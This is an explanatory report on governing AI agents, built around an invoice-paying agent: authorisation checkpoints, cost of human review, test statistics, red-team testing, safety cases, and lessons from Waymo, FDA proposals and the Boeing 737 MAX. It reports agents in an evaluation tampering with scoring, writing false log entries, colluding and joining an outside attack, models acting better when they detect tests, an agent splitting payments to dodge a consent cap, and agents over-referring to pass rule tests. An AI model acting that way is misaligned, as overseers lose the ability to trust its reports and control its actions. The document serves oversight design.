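More than 500 comments gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but objects that neither manufacturers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. The line between non-directive and action-directing output is not obvious, so manufacturers may describe similar devices differently. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples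 from different fields of medicine.

Its other main objection is to "sharp discontinuities". If a small difference in description moves a device into a category with far heavier requirements, manufacturers will design devices to avoid that category instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber represents manufacturers, who have an interest in lighter requirements, but the objection also holds for internal boards. Suppose payments of €5,000 and over need a clerk's consent and smaller ones get no check at all. A dishonest supplier then has an incentive to send two invoices for €4,900. The company can make the change in scrutiny less abrupt by checking a random sample of the smaller payments and requiring two signatures on very large ones. Some jumps will remain, since a person either looks at a payment or doesn't.

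### Authorising single actions

An autonomy level approved in advance has to be enforced each time the agent tries to act. Singapore's SAFR framework (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published on 3 July 2026, describes one way to do this. It puts a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann, lists four components: a check of the agent's identity, a repository of rules, an engine that compares the proposed action with the rules, and a log that shows any tampering.

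The engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or "observe" it. According to Fintech News Singapore, "observe" means the action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay a supplier €12,000. The checkpoint confirms which agent made the proposal, then looks up the company's rules. If the sum matches the order and falls below the cap, the payment goes through. If the supplier's account number changed last week, the engine escalates the payment to a person. If the company has already paid the same invoice, the engine denies the payment. An unusual but permitted payment could go through under observation. In each case the log records the proposal, the rules and the result.

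A company can build the agent so that it creates the necessary record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is useful for an agent bought from a vendor, because the company doesn't have to rely on the vendor's controls. It protects the company only if the agent has no other route to the payment system. The white paper includes use cases from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and the bank OCBC.

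SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future guidance. The commentary in Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its supervision. The commentary also describes the checkpoint as replacing a human approver.

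For many actions, a software check is a reasonable substitute for human review. Software can compare 10,000 payments with 10,000 orders without the lapses in attention a person would have. But it can apply only the rules and data it has. If a forged letter has already changed the account on file, a payment to the thief will match the file and the order and fall within the cap, so the checkpoint will let it through. A rule that escalates the first payment to any changed account would close this gap, provided that someone thought to include it and the reviewer checks the payment before approving it.

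### The cost of checking

The company has limited staff, so it needs to know where an hour of checking prevents the most damage. The figures below are assumptions for the example, and a real applicant would have to replace them with its own.

Suppose 50 suppliers a month ask to change their bank details, the agent handles 1% of the requests wrongly, and each mistake costs €40,000. That is half a mistake a month on average, for an expected loss of €20,000. A clerk could check each request by calling the supplier on a number the company had before the request arrived. If the calls catch 90% of the mistakes, the expected loss falls to €2,000 a month. At ten minutes a call, the clerk spends a little over eight hours a month to save €18,000, or about €2,160 an hour.

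Fraud may not occur at the average error rate. An honest mistake in one letter has little to do with the next, but a thief who finds a wording that deceives the agent will use it again. Five successful forgeries in one month would cost €200,000. A 1% error rate measured on ordinary letters doesn't account for this risk, so the call-back is worth more than the calculation suggests.

Checking how the agent reads invoices is much less worthwhile. At one minute each, 10,000 checks take 167 hours. An agent that is right 99% of the time misreads 100 invoices, and if a clerk needs ten minutes to correct each one later, the corrections take 17 hours. The company would therefore spend ten hours checking for every hour it saved on corrections. This holds only for errors caught before the company pays, as most misread totals should be when the agent compares them with the order.

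Payments lie in between. A two-minute check of every payment takes 333 hours a month, the work of two full-time clerks. It would also use all the time the dossier allows, since the applicant promised to cut clerks' work from six minutes an invoice to two. Checking only the 800 largest payments takes 27 hours. If errors are equally common among large and small payments, that group will include eight of the 100 wrong payments, and the other 92 will go out without a person checking them.

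Ninety-two wrong payments a month would be alarming for some companies, but much depends on the kind of error. An honest supplier who is paid twice can return the money or deduct it from the next invoice. Software can also stop most duplicates, and most sums that differ from the order, without taking up a clerk's time. Most of the payments the company can't recover are to accounts that belong to someone other than the supplier, so it makes sense for a clerk to check the first payment to every changed account as well. That adds at most 50 checks, or less than two hours.

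### Whether a person's approval protects anyone

The calculation assumed that a clerk will usually find an error when checking, but IMDA warns that automation bias has become a bigger concern as agents have become more capable. It recommends that organisations require approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps and regularly audit whether the oversight still works. The May 2026 version of its framework adds that organisations should monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

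The share of requests that people approve is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a clerk approves all 800 of the largest payments without reading them. If the agent is right 99% of the time, 792 of those approvals are correct. A perfect clerk would have approved just those 792, a rate of 99% instead of 100%, so a manager who saw only the two rates could easily think both clerks were doing the job. The rates move closer together as the agent improves.

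The manager can learn more from the response times in the log. If a proper check takes two minutes and the clerk usually approves within four seconds, the clerk isn't doing the check. A slow response is weaker evidence, because the clerk may have been away from the desk rather than checking.

A year of records on bank details would contain only about six mistakes, too few to show whether a clerk is careful or just lucky. The company could instead occasionally send itself forged letters and count how many the clerks' calls expose. If clerks skip half the calls, the catch rate falls from 90% to 45% and the expected loss rises from €2,000 to €11,000 a month, even though the company still has a written procedure and a person's name beside every change.

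Checking more payments can also reduce protection. Suppose, using invented rates, that a clerk catches 90% of the errors when examining only the 800 largest payments, but 30% when examining all 10,000. With the short list, the clerk finds about seven of the eight errors in the largest payments. With the full list, the clerk finds 30 errors in total but only two or three of those eight. Which result is better depends on how much money the errors in the smaller payments involve. The board should at least ask how many approvals each person will handle in a day, since a clerk with 476 payments a day has about a minute for each, half the time the check is supposed to take.

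Approval works best when the approver has information that the agent lacks. A clerk who approves a payment after reading the agent's summary of a forged letter is relying on the same letter as the agent. Calling the supplier back is a real check because the supplier knows whether it has changed banks. For payments, the clerk should see the original invoice and the date of the last change to the account, instead of the agent's explanation of why the payment is correct.

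If nobody responds to a request for consent, the request should expire as a refusal wherever the action is hard to undo. This can delay payments and annoy suppliers, and a long queue will tempt clerks to approve in bulk, but it is easier for the company to make up for a late payment than to recover stolen money.

### Levels for the five steps

The table applies ExxonMobil's levels to the invoice agent. For emails, the assumptions are that 200 messages a month offer or accept a price change and that a clerk needs three minutes for each.

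| Step | Level | What a person does | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | A3, no approval | Corrects misreadings that come to light later | 17 |
| Match it to the order | A3, no approval | Handles the cases the agent can't match | Depends on the number of cases |
| Settle mismatches by email | A3 for questions; A2 for anything that changes a price | Reads and sends every message that could commit the company | 10 |
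| Change bank details | A2 | Calls the supplier on a known number and enters the change | 8 |
| Release the payment | A3, with consent for some payments | Approves the 800 largest and the first to each changed account | 28 |

The total is about 63 hours, plus the time for unmatched invoices, compared with 1,000 hours if clerks do everything. The agent may well be capable of C4 work, and a vendor would probably demonstrate it handling an invoice from start to finish, but the autonomy level for bank details would still be A2.

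The smaller payments fit A3 only with an added safeguard. Once the money has left, the company may be unable to get it back, and an agent that takes irreversible actions without approval is closer to A4. Holding each day's payments until the next morning would give the company a chance to cancel them. This veto is useful only if the company checks the payments during the delay, for example by comparing the day's total with the usual amount and having a named clerk look into any difference.

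Some of these levels depend heavily on the assumed accuracy. If tests showed that the agent got only 97% of payments right, 276 of the 9,200 payments that nobody checks each month would be wrong, and the board would have good reason to require consent for many more of them or to refuse the payment step altogether. The level for bank details depends on accuracy much less. Even if the agent handled 99.9% of the changes correctly, the expected loss without call-backs would be €2,000 a month. Eight hours of calls would prevent €1,800 of that loss, which is more than most companies pay a clerk for a day's work.

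## What evidence to demand before approval

The autonomy levels for the invoice agent are based on assumptions, such as that the agent is 99% accurate and that clerks catch 90% of the mistakes they look for. The applicant has to measure these figures before the board can rely on them. Some measurements take a night of computer time, while others take months or put real money at risk. The applicant should start with the quick, low-risk ones, because an agent that misreads one invoice in ten isn't worth testing in a live trial.

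### Tests of the task and of the rules

The easiest tests to run use old cases with known answers. The technical team gives the agent last year's invoices and compares its results with what the company should have paid. The team can run thousands of cases overnight and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

Some of the recorded answers will be wrong. If clerks overpaid a supplier last year and nobody noticed, the test will count the agent's correct total as an error, so someone has to check the cases where the agent and the records disagree. Old cases are also a poor test of the agent's emails to suppliers, because a supplier's next message depends on what the agent wrote.

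An agent can complete a task and still break a rule. Suppose it may not release more than €10,000 without consent, and it pays a €12,000 invoice in two halves. The right supplier gets the right amount, so a test that checks only whether the task was completed records a success. For each prohibition in the dossier, testers should create cases in which breaking the rule is the easiest way to finish the job. For example, a supplier might threaten to stop deliveries unless the agent accepts a higher price today, or a large payment might fall due while the approver is on holiday.

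When software is supposed to enforce the rule, the testers should also send the forbidden request straight to the payment system, using the agent's credentials. If the payment goes through, the company is relying entirely on the agent's good behaviour.

An agent could pass every rule test by referring everything to a person. If it referred a fifth of the month's 10,000 invoices, clerks spending six minutes on each would need 200 hours to review them. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises a similar concern about tools that decide whether a patient needs more urgent care. As Arnold & Porter explain, both too much and too little escalation can be unsafe. The test report should therefore count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones.

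### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent handles 3,000 test invoices without a mistake. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would still do this about one time in twenty, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. The test therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, but no stronger claim.

If there are no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that nobody had in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

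The exact number of clean cases needed is ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* is the success rate to demonstrate. For a 99.9% success rate at 95% confidence, that is 2,995 cases, according to the documentation of the software library *reliability*. If the agent fails once, it needs 4,742 cases to support the same claim. The table applies these numbers to the company, which receives about 476 invoices a working day but only 50 requests a month to change bank details.

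| Failure rate to rule out | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure | Time to collect clean invoices | Time to collect clean bank changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | Less than a day | 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6 working days | 5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | 3 months | 50 years |

In a week, the company can learn a good deal about how the agent reads invoices, but it would need five years of real requests to support an equally strong claim about how the agent handles bank details. This is another reason to keep a person in charge of that step.

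Requiring a perfect run also leads boards to refuse agents that meet the standard. An agent that fails once in 3,000 cases has a third of the 1 in 1,000 failure rate allowed, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. It would have a 53% chance of passing a test of 4,742 cases that allows one failure. The board should choose between the two tests in advance. If the applicant can start with 2,995 cases and extend the test to 4,742 after one failure, an agent right at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

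A board reviewing payment agents would accept one that gets 99% of payments right but might refuse one that gets 97% right. In a test of 1,000 payments, the better agent would make about 10 mistakes and the worse one about 30. If the board allowed at most 20 mistakes, the worse agent would pass about 3% of the time, and the better one would almost never fail.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent reads either all the invoices in a layout correctly or none of them. The company has then tested only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The applicant should therefore report the number of suppliers, layouts and languages as well as the number of invoices.

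The board also needs to know how many times the applicant ran the test. If a team tests ten versions that each fail once in 1,000 cases on average, each version has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 cases without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. A dossier containing only the successful run would look the same as one from a team that tested a single good version.

### Attacks by testers

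The company also needs testers who forge letters, hide instructions in attachments and impersonate managers, because a fraudster will reuse any letter that deceives the agent.

A successful attack proves there is a weakness, which the technical team can try to fix. A failed attack is harder to interpret. Three thousand failed attacks don't show that fewer than one in a thousand future attacks will work, because a cleverer fraudster may try something the testers didn't think of. The result means more if the testers were skilled, had plenty of time and knew how the agent worked, so the dossier should record all three.

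The board can also learn from how quickly testers find new kinds of successful attack. If they were still finding one every day when the budget ran out, there are probably more to find. If two good testers have found nothing new for three weeks, the board has more reason for confidence.

### Shadow mode and small live trials

In shadow mode, the agent works on real cases while people still make every decision. For example, it could spend a month proposing what to do with each incoming invoice while clerks process them as usual. The cases are current, and no supplier suffers if the agent is wrong. Clerks should decide before they see the agent's proposal, or they may copy its mistakes.

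Someone then has to decide who was right in each disagreement. If the clerks and the agent each get 1% of invoices wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 200 of the 10,000. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each would need about 33 hours. If the agent is right in 110 of those cases and the clerks in 90, the difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the invoices on which they agreed, because both may have accepted the same forged letter.

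Shadow mode can't reveal the effects of the agent's own actions. The agent might draft a blunt email that a clerk never sends, so nobody finds out that it would have offended the supplier. The company also doesn't learn whether clerks will stay alert once the agent does most of the work.

A small live trial can answer some of these questions. The company might let the agent release 300 payments of up to €500 each to established suppliers. It could lose at most €150,000, and at a 1% error rate it should expect three wrong payments. If all 300 payments are correct, the company can rule out an error rate above about 1% for payments of this kind. It learns much less about large payments, which attract more determined fraudsters.

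### Disasters too rare to test

The worst failures of a good system are too rare to measure in a trial. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule above, the cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

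Even this assumes the cars perform perfectly. If they caused deaths at the same rate as people, it would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, to estimate the rate to within 20%. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one could be informative. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't show the cars are safe with respect to deaths, and that the problem gets harder as the cars improve.

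The same holds for the invoice agent. If the board wants evidence that a catastrophic failure, such as paying a whole day's invoices to a thief, will happen less than once in ten years, the company would need to run the agent for about 30 years without one. It would also have to keep the agent unchanged throughout, though the vendor may replace the model every few months.

Evidence from other sources can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a cautious form of Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with the confidence people had before testing. If that confidence is strong, self-driving cars need to drive 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. But after 43 deaths, the method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods it was compared with.

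The company could do a similar calculation. Suppose the board is already 90% sure that the agent practically never fails at some step, and cautiously assumes that if this is wrong, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. About 750 clean cases would raise its confidence to 95%, compared with 3,000 if it had no earlier evidence. But the 90% must be based on stronger evidence than the vendor's reputation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high confidence beforehand could make testing driverless cars feasible, but that each software version still needs some road testing.

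### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller claims that people can check and gives evidence for each. Safety cases are mainly useful for failures that are too serious to learn about by letting them happen.

For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that forged letters will cost the company no more than they do now. The applicant could support it with three smaller claims:

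- the agent can't write to supplier records, as shown by failed attempts with its credentials;
- a clerk confirms each change by calling a number the company already had, as shown by tests with planted forgeries;
- the first payment to a changed account waits for a person's consent, as shown by tests of the payment system.

Suppose the calls miss 10% of forgeries, and the check on the first payment misses 20% of the forgeries that get past the calls. Then 2% of forgeries lead to a payment. If the company receives 12 forged letters a year, it should expect one loss about every four years. It could never have measured this rate in a trial, but it can measure how often each safeguard misses a forgery. Engineers make similar calculations to show that an aircraft meets a numerical safety target.

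Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the same clerk does both checks and approves the payment because of a note reading "supplier called", the second check adds almost nothing. Then about 10% of forgeries get through, and the company loses money more than once a year. Reviewers should check such assumptions carefully, because the conclusion can be wrong by a factor of five even when the evidence for each safeguard is excellent.

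One weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want approval. A long, well-organised argument can also give a board more confidence than the evidence justifies. Having someone else write the argument or try to refute it helps, as does including the strongest known objections.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published one of the more detailed accounts of an internal approval procedure. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria the company uses before it deploys a new version of its driving system. Each approval covers specified software and hardware on a particular vehicle, for a particular service.

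| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | The causes of possible hazards, including malfunctions and foreseeable misuse, and whether the remedies work |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it responds to dangerous actions by other road users, compared with a benchmark such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
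| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road compliance | Obedience to traffic rules in test scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users interactions | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
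| High severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible consequences of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff deal on time with every remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new dangers on the road and staff respond to them |

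Some of these criteria concern the quality of the company's work more than the car's driving. A system could have a very low predicted collision rate and still fall short because engineers had not finished the hazard analysis. The evidence includes tests of the new version and road data from earlier versions that drive similarly.

Waymo sets targets before each round of evaluation but doesn't combine the results into one score. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet add up such different risks numerically, so senior staff weigh them together. No criterion formally takes priority, and missing one target seldom decides the outcome. But single events have blocked a whole deployment and have led Waymo to restrict an active one.

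Each criterion has an owner, a technical specialist who proposes targets and writes a report on the new version. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, a group of senior technical and management staff, then reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the whole process. Engineering, product, operations, safety and legal staff take part at every level.

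The Safety Board decides whether and how to deploy the system. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, release the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and allow fewer miles in cities where the evidence is weaker. An invoice company could similarly exclude foreign suppliers or cap the number of payments in the first month.

A separate team of safety experts writes Waymo's safety case. The specialists who are responsible for the criteria check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This reduces the risk that people will argue for their own work, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

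Outsiders can't judge how strict the procedure is, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that data collected after deployment confirm the company's predictions, but it doesn't compare predicted and actual crash rates. Favarò and colleagues also warn that the criteria aren't sufficient for a company that lacks the processes behind them.

Weighing all the evidence together is sensible when there are many different kinds, but it makes it easier for managers to explain away a bad result. A board for the invoice agent could set a few absolute conditions alongside its general judgement. For example, it could refuse to approve the payment step if testers even once get the agent to pay a new account without a person's consent.

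### Autonomy cases, certificates and assisted evaluation

A company that buys an agent may not be able to repeat all of the vendor's tests. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue certificates describing an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would submit an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but argues that the agent operates at a particular level. Other developers and other agents could then use the certificate to learn how the agent behaves.

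This could be useful when agents from different companies work together. If a supplier's agent negotiates with the invoice agent, it matters whether either will consult a person before agreeing to a price. A certificate would show that without either company having to reveal its software.

The certificate would not show that the agent is accurate, or that its level suits the job. It could also go out of date quickly. If the company removed a consent button, the agent would move to a higher level even with the same model and tools. The company's own board would still have to compare the certificate with the system it intends to run.

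Feng and colleagues also object that most agent tests measure only how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself. They suggest assisted evaluation, in which a user works with the agent during the test. Suppose the invoice agent settles 70 of 100 disputes correctly by itself, but 95 when it may ask a clerk one question about each. The company could then compare the cost of 100 short answers with the cost of 25 more mistakes. However, the result depends on the helper, and clerks who know they are part of a test may answer more carefully than they would on a busy workday.

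### Examining agents as if they were doctors

The FDA is considering an approach that borrows from how hospitals and licensing bodies assess clinicians. Regulators have traditionally tested medical software on a representative sample of inputs. Generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that, according to agency statements quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Examiners test medical students on a selection of skills, rather than on every patient they might meet, and then let them practise under supervision.

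The assessment would begin with standard tests, or benchmarks. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists five areas: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance in different settings. Agents would also have to show they can plan and carry out several steps safely. The FDA would assess the finished device as people will use it, not the underlying model alone.

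Manufacturers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Lenz lists five options: tests on past cases with real patient data, shadow mode, conversations with standardised patients, review by clinicians, and prospective clinical studies, which follow new patients. The choice would depend on the risk, so a manufacturer wouldn't always need a prospective study.

The FDA also has to choose what to compare a device with. According to DHInsights, it suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The two standards could lead to very different decisions, because a device might do better than the median doctor and still miss conditions that a panel would catch. If a doctor will use the device, the FDA might instead assess the two together. An invoice company has the same choice between an average clerk, its best clerk, and a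 clerk who works with the agent.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to broad claims of "competency". It wants systems tested on specific tasks, such as gathering information about a patient or recognising when to refer a case, under the intended conditions of use. The results should show where the system works reliably, where it doesn't and what remains uncertain. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow mode would provide enough evidence.

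The Chamber has the better argument here. An examination for people can be short because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who passes a hard pharmacology paper will almost certainly notice that a patient has stopped breathing. An AI system may do very well on the same paper and still fail at something any nurse would find easy. A high score on an accountancy examination would be weak evidence that the invoice agent can recognise a forged letter. Still, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the FDA also wants to assess each device for its intended use.

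Neither approach settles how much evidence is enough. According to Lenz, the FDA is still asking for advice on sample sizes, and its paper doesn't explain how developers should derive the criteria for passing. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, a trade Lenz says it has been reluctant to make. No medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive, so nobody has tried the competency approach on an approved product.

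### Agents that recognise or exploit a test

AI agents can sometimes change their own marks, though examiners assume that candidates can't. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator that investigated the incident. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models.

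*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common recorded reason was to learn how the scoring system worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Investigators found deliberately false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined. The ones they saw were easy to notice, and the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. These findings show that an agent can treat the scoring system as part of the problem it has to solve. Most of the activity came from an unusually persistent internal model, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary business agent would cheat.

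A system may also recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability or behave better than usual. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The 3/*n* rule offers no protection against such behaviour. It holds only if the agent acts the same way at work as in the test, and if the agent doesn't, the board may learn almost nothing from 3,000 clean cases.

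The applicant can make cheating harder by keeping the answers, the scoring software and the official logs on systems that the agent can't reach. For payments, the reviewer should compare the agent's record of payments with the bank's statement. A surprisingly good score is a reason to read some of the transcripts, especially if the agent solves cases that earlier versions failed.

It is harder to prevent an agent from recognizing a test. Test invoices often have tidy layouts, round sums and invented company names, which an agent might notice. Shadow mode is better because the invoices are real, though an agent may still discover that its proposals never lead to a payment. During a live trial, the company can mix planted cases with genuine ones and block any resulting payments where the agent can't see it. If the agent handles planted forgeries well in the laboratory but badly when they are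 mixed with genuine invoices, the board should rely on the live result.

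## Who checks the evidence: the record of aircraft certification

Most of the evidence in a dossier comes from people who want approval, so somebody else has to check it. A board that did all the checking itself would need as much expertise as the applicant. Aviation regulators have long delegated some of the compliance checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the regulator's behalf. Flying has become extremely safe under this arrangement, but the arrangement also contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

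### How an aircraft type is certified

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, the manufacturer needs a type certificate for it, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues in the United States. The manufacturer and the regulator first agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then writes plans for showing that the design complies with each rule, and carries them out through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. Each aircraft built also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

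Engineers list the ways each system could fail and rate how serious each failure would be. More serious failures have to be rarer, and software that could cause them has to meet more of the objectives in DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
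| Hazardous | A few people die or suffer serious injuries, or the crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough reasoning. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them, which limits each to one per billion hours. A more complex aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures could therefore meet every limit and still have ten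 times as many of these accidents as the regulators intended.

Nobody can test for such a rate directly, since by the 3/*n* rule it would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If each of two sensors gives a false reading in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers also have to look for causes that could disable both at once, such as ice. Under the fail-safe principle, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the company thinks that failure is.

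These calculations don't work for software, which doesn't wear out. Every copy has the same bugs, so a second computer running the same program doesn't protect against them. The standard therefore sets requirements for how developers write and test the program. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program releases a payment only if the sum matches the order and the supplier's account hasn't changed. Level A would require one test in which only a wrong sum stops the payment, and another in which only a changed account does.

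### Why manufacturers check their own aircraft

The engineers who best understand a new flight-control system often work for the company that designed it. Most aviation authorities delegate some checking to industry to draw on expertise they lack, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned this review from a team that included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

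Staffing is another reason. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation at the time of the review, and 45 worked in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office was responsible for Boeing's other airliners as well as the 737. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

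The FAA decides which approvals to delegate to Boeing's authorised representatives and which to retain. These representatives are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides on their promotions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The FAA did not stay sufficiently involved in certifying the 737 MAX.

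### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. At first, Boeing intended it for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely perform, and limited the movement to 0.6 degrees.

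In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly at low speeds near a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA certified the aircraft a year later.

MCAS depended on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two, but the software used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and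 all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

#### A redesign without a new safety assessment

Boeing had assessed the safety of the high-speed version of MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk or safety analysis of the software after Boeing extended it to low speeds. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because it expected the pilots to correct the stabiliser each time.

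MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the new limit increased the longest single movement a pilot might have to counter from about two seconds to about nine.

An earlier version of MCAS, on a Boeing military tanker, used data from at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. The 737 MAX version lacked several of these safeguards, but Boeing's engineers regarded it as nothing new, partly because the tanker already had MCAS.

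The rules for modified aircraft made the danger easier to miss. A manufacturer had to examine the parts it changed and any parts that the change affected. Boeing hadn't changed the angle sensors, and MCAS didn't affect them. But a faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to move the stabiliser, which made a sensor failure much more serious. The reviewers recommended that manufacturers also examine anything that affects the change.

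An invoice company could make the same mistake if it let its agent automatically pay the account on file. A review of changed software might leave out the supplier file because the file hadn't changed. But an error in the file that a clerk could previously have caught before payment would now send money to the wrong account.

#### Four seconds to react

Under FAA guidance, test pilots often allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three seconds to react. Boeing used the resulting four seconds as a design assumption. In that time the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight.

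Boeing had evidence that four seconds could be too short for a pilot to respond. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". In internal documents, Boeing described four seconds as typical but repeatedly mentioned the slow reaction from 2015. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the company never told the FAA about the result, and no rule specifically required it to.

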